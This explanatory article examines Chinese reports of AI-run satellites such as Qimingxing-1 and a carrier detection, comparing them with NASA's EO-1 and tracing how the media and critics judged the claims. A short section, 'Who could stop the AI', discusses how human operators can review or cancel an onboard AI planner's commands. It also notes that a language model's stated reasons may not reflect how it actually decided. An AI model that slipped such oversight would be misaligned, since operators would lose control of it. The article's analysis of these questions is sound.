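The team also said, in Chen's paraphrase, that AI already recognised images, drew flight paths and helped to avoid collisions in space, but that nobody had given it control of a satellite. If this claim covered the whole world, it was wrong, because AI had been given control of a satellite about twenty years earlier.

In May 1999 an AI program called the Remote Agent flew on NASA's Deep Space One probe for about 48 hours, twice as long as the Qimingxing-1 experiment. Chien and colleagues report that a later NASA program they developed, the Autonomous Sciencecraft, controlled the Earth-observing satellite EO-1 experimentally from 2003 and became the satellite's main operations system in November 2004.

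On 7 May 2004, EO-1 photographed Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, at 13:40 GMT. By 14:47 its onboard software had detected increased heat, and by 15:03 it had scheduled another look, dropping an observation of the volcano Stromboli to make room. The satellite first reported the detection to the ground at 15:58, nearly an hour after the new plan was complete, and photographed Erebus again at 20:10. The usual procedure, in which people analysed the first image and planned the second, would have taken 12 to 26 days. The planning software ran on a computer that executed about four million instructions a second, a tiny fraction of what a phone can do.

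The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that led the project, says EO-1 had taken 67,104 images by the time it retired in 2017. Scientists set the priorities by sending up a ranked list of targets. According to JPL, if the software found no fresh lava in an image, it could use the opportunity to image the next target on the list. EO-1 was therefore already filling spare time from a ranked list, using a planner in orbit rather than on the ground.

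The new part of the Wuhan work may have been the size of its list of targets. Wu and colleagues wanted a worldwide database that would keep a satellite in use without scientists or customers having to name targets. That is a useful idea for an underused satellite. In their abstract, they do not claim to be the first to put AI in charge of a satellite.

The team later worked on planning in orbit. *A Fast and Accurate Orbit Prediction Method* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to predict a satellite's position using its limited onboard computing power. The satellite needs this prediction to calculate when a target will come into view. The method predicted 72 hours of an orbit to within 4 kilometres and took about 13 seconds on average. For simulated targets, it predicted the start of imaging to within 0.2 seconds.

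JPL has meanwhile addressed a weakness of planning by weather forecast with Dynamic Targeting, first flown in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized commercial satellite (JPL, *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter*, 2025). The satellite tilts its camera 40 to 50 degrees forward and photographs the ground ahead. One onboard program marks the clouds, another chooses where to point, and the satellite tilts back in time to photograph the clear areas as it passes over them. The process takes 60 to 90 seconds. *Dynamic Targeting* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the flights continued in August.

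In the invented case, a satellite that looked ahead would find A clear three times in ten, and would then photograph A and C for a score of 14. Otherwise it would keep to B and C, with an expected score of 9.4. The average is 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 9.4, or about 10.8, which is about 15 per cent more than the best plan based on the forecast. A planner on the ground cannot make that gain because it has to choose before the satellite arrives.

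Physically turning a satellite is a separate task, which AI took over later. On 30 October 2025, between 11:40 and 11:49 Central European Time, a program from the University of Würzburg in Germany turned the small satellite InnoCube to a specified attitude, or orientation, using its reaction wheels. Reaction wheels are spinning discs inside a satellite; when a motor speeds one up, the satellite turns the other way. IT Home's *The world's first AI satellite attitude control in orbit verification* (2025) explains that the program had learned by trial and error in a simulator, a method called deep reinforcement learning.

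The university called this a world first. That would conflict with an AI having had full control of Qimingxing-1 two years earlier, but the Wuhan program only chose which places to observe, and the satellite's ordinary software did the turning. In the Würzburg test, the AI itself turned the satellite to a direction that people had chosen. The Shanghai Academy of Spaceflight Technology, a Chinese state developer, used similarly broad language for another kind of autonomy when it announced a "new era of self-driving commercial satellites" with a pair it launched in November 2024. All About Industries reports that these satellites should also be able to leave orbit on their own.

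Chen's article returned to the 2021 detection of the US aircraft carrier as a Chinese precedent, but changed some details. It called the American exercise "unpublicised", although Chen's story of the year before had cited the US Navy on it and the Navy had published photographs. It also credited the detection to a "small" satellite, although Beijing-3, the most likely candidate, weighs about fifty times as much as Qimingxing-1.

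### Who could stop the AI

Chen asked two Chinese space scientists about the risks of giving AI more control, and both spoke anonymously. The first, who was in Shanghai and had no part in the research, was not concerned. The scientist said "Beijing flight control" would keep a close watch, and a human operator would cut the AI off immediately if it tried "anything funny".

If the planner is on the ground, an operator can realistically review its commands before sending them and hold them back if necessary. Once the commands are on board, the operator has to wait for the next contact to cancel them. If the planner itself is in orbit, there may be no list to read beforehand. Wuhan University built Qimingxing-1 for its own teachers and students to operate, but Chen does not make clear whether anyone checked the AI's commands during the 24 hours and let them through.

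NASA's engineers met less dramatic problems on EO-1 than an AI trying something funny. Chien and colleagues describe a device due to switch on at 10 o'clock. The command had to go out slightly early, and if the device also started early, the planner counted its power use twice, once as measured and once as scheduled for 10. In the worst case, it then deleted later observations to prevent a power shortage that didn't exist. A human override also needs its own engineering, because when operators commanded the satellite directly, the software detected changes it could not account for, and its reaction could upset much of the schedule.

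The second scientist, in Beijing, had experience with ChatGPT and worried that a large language model could gain access to flight control and learn to operate a satellite. "Do we really want the AI to decide what we see and hear?" the scientist asked. As far as the article and the abstract show, the Wuhan program was not a language model, but the question applies to any program that chooses what a satellite photographs. With a planner like the one in the invented case, people can at least find the score that ruled out a target, whereas a language model's stated reason may not be how it made the choice.

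Chen also asked ChatGPT what it would do as a satellite operator on a quiet day with no assignment. It answered that it would run maintenance checks, update software, calibrate instruments and "explore new areas of interest". Its list included the Great Barrier Reef, the Amazon rainforest, the Himalayas, the Sahara and the Antarctic Peninsula, because it said human activity and climate change were affecting them. ChatGPT had no orbit, cloud forecast or table of target values to work with, so its answer does not help explain why the Wuhan planner chose Patna.

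## How analysts, other media and critics judged the reports

Most people who commented on these stories seem to have relied on the English articles rather than the Chinese papers behind them. Some relied on retellings, which sometimes made stronger claims than the articles did.

### The carrier claim in other media

Chen cited "a new study by Chinese space scientists" as his source for the detection of the USS Harry S. Truman, and the headline ended with "researchers say". He wrote in the opening paragraphs that the satellite had alerted Beijing and that Beijing "could" use satellites of this kind for live streaming.

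Some outlets, including the EurAsian Times in *Tracking America*, presented the detection as a claim by Chinese researchers. The EurAsian Times added that their employer, DFH Satellite, belongs to the state's space industry. International Business Times also credited the study, but opened by writing that the satellite helps the PLA "trace the movements of U.S. aircraft carriers", which made one reported detection sound like a regular service for the armed forces.

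The Nigerian website Money Central, citing Yang Fang's paper, reported that the PLA itself had used the satellite to detect and "live stream" the Truman. In his opening paragraphs, Chen described streaming only as a possibility and attributed the report of the detection to employees of a satellite manufacturer.

The National Interest, in *China Has 'AI Satellites' to Track Navy Aircraft Carriers*, included the words "if true" but wrote incorrectly that "Xi's government" had made the claim in June 2021. The claim came from a paper that Yang's team published in April 2022. The error matters because a government and a satellite maker have different reasons to exaggerate. The article also quoted the commentator Brandon Weichert, who stated as fact that the carrier's movements "were live streamed to Beijing's naval war planners".

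Asia Times credited the Truman story to the SCMP in one article. In a later article, it repeated the story in nearly the same words but did not name the newspaper, so the detection read like an established fact.

The SCMP also stated the claim less carefully. In its 2023 article on Qimingxing-1, the newspaper wrote, without attribution, that the satellite's images had "allowed the Chinese military to monitor the exercise in almost real time". Half a dozen outlets have carried the Truman story, but they all appear to rely on one newspaper's account of a single research paper.

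### What commentators concluded

Asia Times used the tracking stories and a simulation by researchers at the North University of China to suggest that US carriers might end up with limited roles in safer waters. In the simulation, 24 hypersonic missiles sank the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford and its escorts. Asia Times also cited Mike Fredenburg, who had written in the Epoch Times that China could now scan vast areas of ocean and send targeting data to missile sites in real time.

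To sink a carrier this way, China would have to find it, track it, pass its position to a missile unit and get a missile through its defences. The Truman detection, if accurate, covers only the first step, in peacetime and near the ship's home coast. The simulation covers the last step, but only on a computer.

Gordon Chang, a commentator on China, drew even broader conclusions from the Qimingxing-1 story. He told Fox News that China was "roaring ahead, as its 24-hour satellite experiment shows". He argued that the United States therefore had to keep developing AI as fast as it could, because China alone could prevent humanity from adopting safeguards. A test of target selection on a small university satellite is weak evidence of how fast China is advancing in AI generally, and no evidence of whether it would accept limits.

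Matt McInnis of the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, was more cautious in the same article. He said that Beijing saw AI as a way to leapfrog the US military, but asked whether China would let AI make decisions that people had traditionally made, and whether it could build AI that it trusted and controlled. He suggested that Xi Jinping's doubts about the loyalty and competence of party personnel made AI more attractive. His argument is about Chinese strategy in general and does not depend on the Wuhan team's experiment.

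The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near-harm from AI, reproduces the South China Morning Post's article as report 2933. The entry has no incident number and no assessment by the database. Its inclusion is not evidence that anything went wrong during the 24 hours.

### Technical and official judgements

Charles Clancy of MITRE, whom Fox News also interviewed, was much less impressed than Chang. He said the AI did not look "particularly revolutionary" and companies such as BlackSky, a US satellite operator, already used similar methods. He acknowledged that the model's details were unknown, but guessed that it picked out ground targets from imagery. That guess does not fit the abstract of the Wuhan paper, which describes a database of targets and a planning model. His broader judgement still holds, since NASA's EO-1 satellite had already been planning its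 own observations for years.

The State Department did not judge the reports. A spokesperson told Fox News that the department knew of them and referred questions to Wuhan University and the Chinese government.

Task & Purpose covered the carrier story in *US Navy aircraft carriers may be useless in a war with China* and told readers it had not independently verified the claim. The US Navy passed the site's questions to the Pentagon, which did not comment. The lack of comment is hard to interpret, because a military has little reason to tell a rival whether the rival's satellites work.

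The site's experts disagreed about what the detection would mean. Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, said that a carrier's only defence near Taiwan against China's long-range missiles was to hide. "If this report is true", he said, that defence was gone. He also said that, even if the story was false, military analysts had long expected AI to speed up the search through satellite images. The milder view is easier to accept, because a single detection doesn't show that China can follow a carrier that is trying to hide.

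Jerry Hendrix, a retired Navy captain, explained how software might distinguish a carrier from a merchant ship of similar size. A supertanker can be larger, but it doesn't turn into the wind to launch aircraft. A program could check for this by comparing the ship's heading, which is often visible from its wake, with weather data. That could reduce false alarms, although a carrier that isn't launching aircraft doesn't need to face the wind.

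Brent Sadler, another retired captain, now at the conservative Heritage Foundation, doubted that detection would lead to a successful strike. He said that China's "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, were long and that carrier groups were hard targets. Sadler cited Ocean Venture, a 1981 exercise in which US carriers avoided detection by Soviet satellites. He said carriers could still do this, but conceded that the Navy had not demonstrated it in a comparable way since. China also has far more satellites to search with than the Soviet Union had in 1981.

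US government assessments put more weight on the size of that fleet than on any single test. According to SatNews' *DoD Report* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report on China counted more than 510 Chinese satellites for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. They carry optical, multispectral, radar and radio-frequency sensors, and let the PLA track US carrier groups with increasingly frequent passes. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* gives the same number. Radio-frequency satellites can locate a ship by its own transmissions.

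A US official quoted by the defence news site TWZ said that China had built the satellites to "cue their long-range fire weapons". *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines what AI the PLA is trying to acquire. It advises Washington to invest in deception and in ways to counter Chinese sensors, because of the PLA's interest in AI surveillance at sea and in space. *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency published a 130-page survey of threats in space.

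These assessments make it more plausible that China wants what Chen's stories describe and is building much of it. But none of the organisations best placed to check the stories appears to have published a test of the Truman detection or the Qimingxing-1 experiment. These organisations include the Pentagon, CSET, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute.

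US officials commented in April 2026 on some Chinese claims about AI surveillance, but those claims concerned other systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) covers MizarVision and a second Hangzhou company, Jing'an Technology, which also uses AI to track US forces. Jing'an released what it said was a recording of two US B-2 stealth bombers talking, then later deleted it. Officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese firms could penetrate such communications. One official said that even if the capability did not exist yet, "the big picture concern is the intent".

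The article includes one possible connection to Chen's subject. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said he understood that MizarVision bought many images from the Jilin constellation, which includes the satellites in the SCMP's video-tracking story. But officials' doubts about intercepted radio traffic don't bear on whether software can follow a car in Jilin-1 video. Kari Bingen of CSIS also told Congress that month that MizarVision had "publicly showcased" its ability to track US forces, according to The Washington Times. This again describes a company's own demonstration.

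### Checks against the Chinese papers

The most detailed checks of the SCMP's science coverage come from Pekingnology. In 2025 its author, Zichen Wang, compared nine of the newspaper's science stories with the Chinese papers behind them. Wang accused the SCMP of relying on a single paper without consulting outside experts, presenting early work as finished, and adding military or political context that the research did not support.

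The most detailed example is a March 2025 article about a deep-sea cable cutter that, according to its headline, "could reset the world order". The newspaper wrote that the device could cut undersea cables at depths of up to 4,000 metres, but the researchers had tested it in a water tank, where it cut armoured cable 60 millimetres thick. The tool weighed 5.14 kilograms in water. The newspaper gave the tool's stated purpose as civilian salvage and seabed mining, then discussed how China might cut cables near Guam.

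Wang also found that the journal, *Mechanical Engineer*, promises authors a decision within five working days and charges them to publish, so the newspaper's description of the paper as "peer-reviewed" may not mean much. Bloomberg, CNN and several think tanks had picked up the story by then.

The newspaper also reported that Chinese researchers had made the F-22 stealth fighter appear 60,000 times larger on radar. Wang counted 21 uses of "F-22" in the article and none in the paper, which describes a computer simulation of how to share out radar resources.

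Wang is not an engineer, as he acknowledges when discussing the radar paper. He mocks the cable cutter's 450-millilitre "fuel tank", but the tool is electric, and the Chinese phrase he quotes refers to the volume of oil inside it. Such oil protects deep-sea equipment from water pressure. The mistake doesn't affect his main point, which anyone can check against the paper's statement that the test took place in a tank.

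On Friday 12 January 2024, the SCMP reported that a PLA laboratory had tested its military AI on Ernie, a language model made by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 per cent in Hong Kong the following Monday, cutting the company's market value by about HK$36 billion. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* attributes the fall to the story.

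The paper proposed a design for a military AI but did not present a working one. Its "experiments" consisted of two questions to Ernie and one to Spark, a rival model. According to Pekingnology, the researchers typed in the questions themselves. The newspaper wrote that the process was "completely free of human involvement". That is a defensible translation of a Chinese word meaning "fully automatic", but the researchers used the word to define their goal, and the newspaper applied it to the test.

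The article also described the scenario as a US invasion of Libya in 2011, but the researchers' question to Ernie lists 24 F-111F bombers, which the US Air Force retired in 1996. The scenario is much closer to the 1986 American air raid on Libya.

The SCMP corrected the article on the Tuesday, after the market had closed. It replaced the claim that the laboratory had "forged a physical link" between its system and Ernie with a statement that the laboratory had tested its system on the model. The correction removed the suggestion of a direct connection between Baidu and the PLA, but did not address Pekingnology's more basic objection that there was no military AI system to test.

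### How far the criticism applies to Chen

According to the 2025 review, a "tiny group" of reporters wrote most of the nine stories. The review deliberately omits their names, and none of the nine stories is about satellites that use AI. The review is therefore evidence about a type of story at the newspaper, and applying it to Chen's satellite reporting is an inference. Other SCMP reporters also cover this field, as Kong's story on the AI "brain" shows.

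The complaint about single sources fits the satellite stories, each of which rests mainly on one paper. Chen consulted two outside scientists about Qimingxing-1 but quoted them only on the risks of giving AI control, not on whether the experiment was sound. The complaint about added military context fits the passages on Patna and Osaka. The charge of presenting early designs as finished products is weaker here because Qimingxing-1 and Ludi Tance 4-01 were both in orbit.

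China in Space, a specialist newsletter, found a similar problem in a May 2025 SCMP report that China planned to arm its Tiangong space station with "self-defence bots". The source was a 90-minute public science talk by Sun Zhibin of the National Space Science Center. The newsletter's *Is China Really Arming Tiangong?* points out that Sun mentioned the robots only briefly, as academic speculation. After the SCMP's report, the Indian broadcaster WION accused China of violating the Outer Space Treaty. China in Space does not name a reporter either.

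There is also a good case for the reporting. Few English-speaking readers could find these papers in a Chinese subscription database or read them. Pekingnology itself calls the SCMP "the most essential global source for news on China today". The satellite stories also name the journal and the lead researcher, so a Chinese reader with access to the database can usually find the paper and check the article. In its profile of Chen, the newspaper promises exclusive stories on research, "some highly controversial or shrouded in secrecy", and a reporter covering such work will often have no second source.

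Neither Chen nor the SCMP appears to have replied publicly to the 2025 review, but the newspaper has corrected some stories. Besides correcting the Baidu article, it rewrote the headline and opening of an August 2024 story that had credited Huawei with a coding method used in a submarine communication test.

### Whether the papers are signals

Some analysts ask why Chinese researchers publish military work at all. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal considered this in *The Humble Brag* (2025), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They examined an SCMP article about a simulated battle in which American anti-ship missiles sank a Chinese destroyer. Because the researchers worked for a state-owned electronics group, Black and Kaushal assumed that the state had encouraged or at least approved their speaking to the newspaper.

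Black and Kaushal suggested several motives for publishing the paper. It might be meant to advertise Chinese electronic warfare, since the simulated destroyer jammed the missiles' radar and satellite navigation before it sank. It might also be meant to make Washington fear that the missile's secrets had leaked, which a false claim could do as well as a true one. Or the institute might simply be promoting its work to the PLA.

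Sean McFate, who teaches in Washington for Syracuse University's Maxwell School, commented on another SCMP story, about a simulated attack on US warships. He says in the school's *McFate Speaks With Fox News About Secret Chinese Lab Simulating an Attack* (2024) that the researchers may have wanted to "freak out the American people and the U.S. Navy".

Approval to publish is weak evidence that Beijing wants to frighten foreigners, though. A scholar at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, took the "very public unveiling" of the cable cutter as a sign of strategic communication. But Pekingnology points out that the paper on the device had been in a Chinese subscription database for about a month before the SCMP wrote about it. If Beijing meant the paper as a warning, it relied on a journalist to deliver it. The SCMP also chooses which of the many Chinese papers to cover, so the heavy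 military emphasis may reflect its choices more than Beijing's.

The Truman paper is at least as likely to be a sales pitch as a threat. Yang's team worked for a company that makes satellites, in a market where most customers are government or military. Those customers could read *Spacecraft Engineering* in Chinese, and detecting a US aircraft carrier is an impressive demonstration. A team with something to sell would also have good reason to publish its best detection and leave out the ships its software missed.
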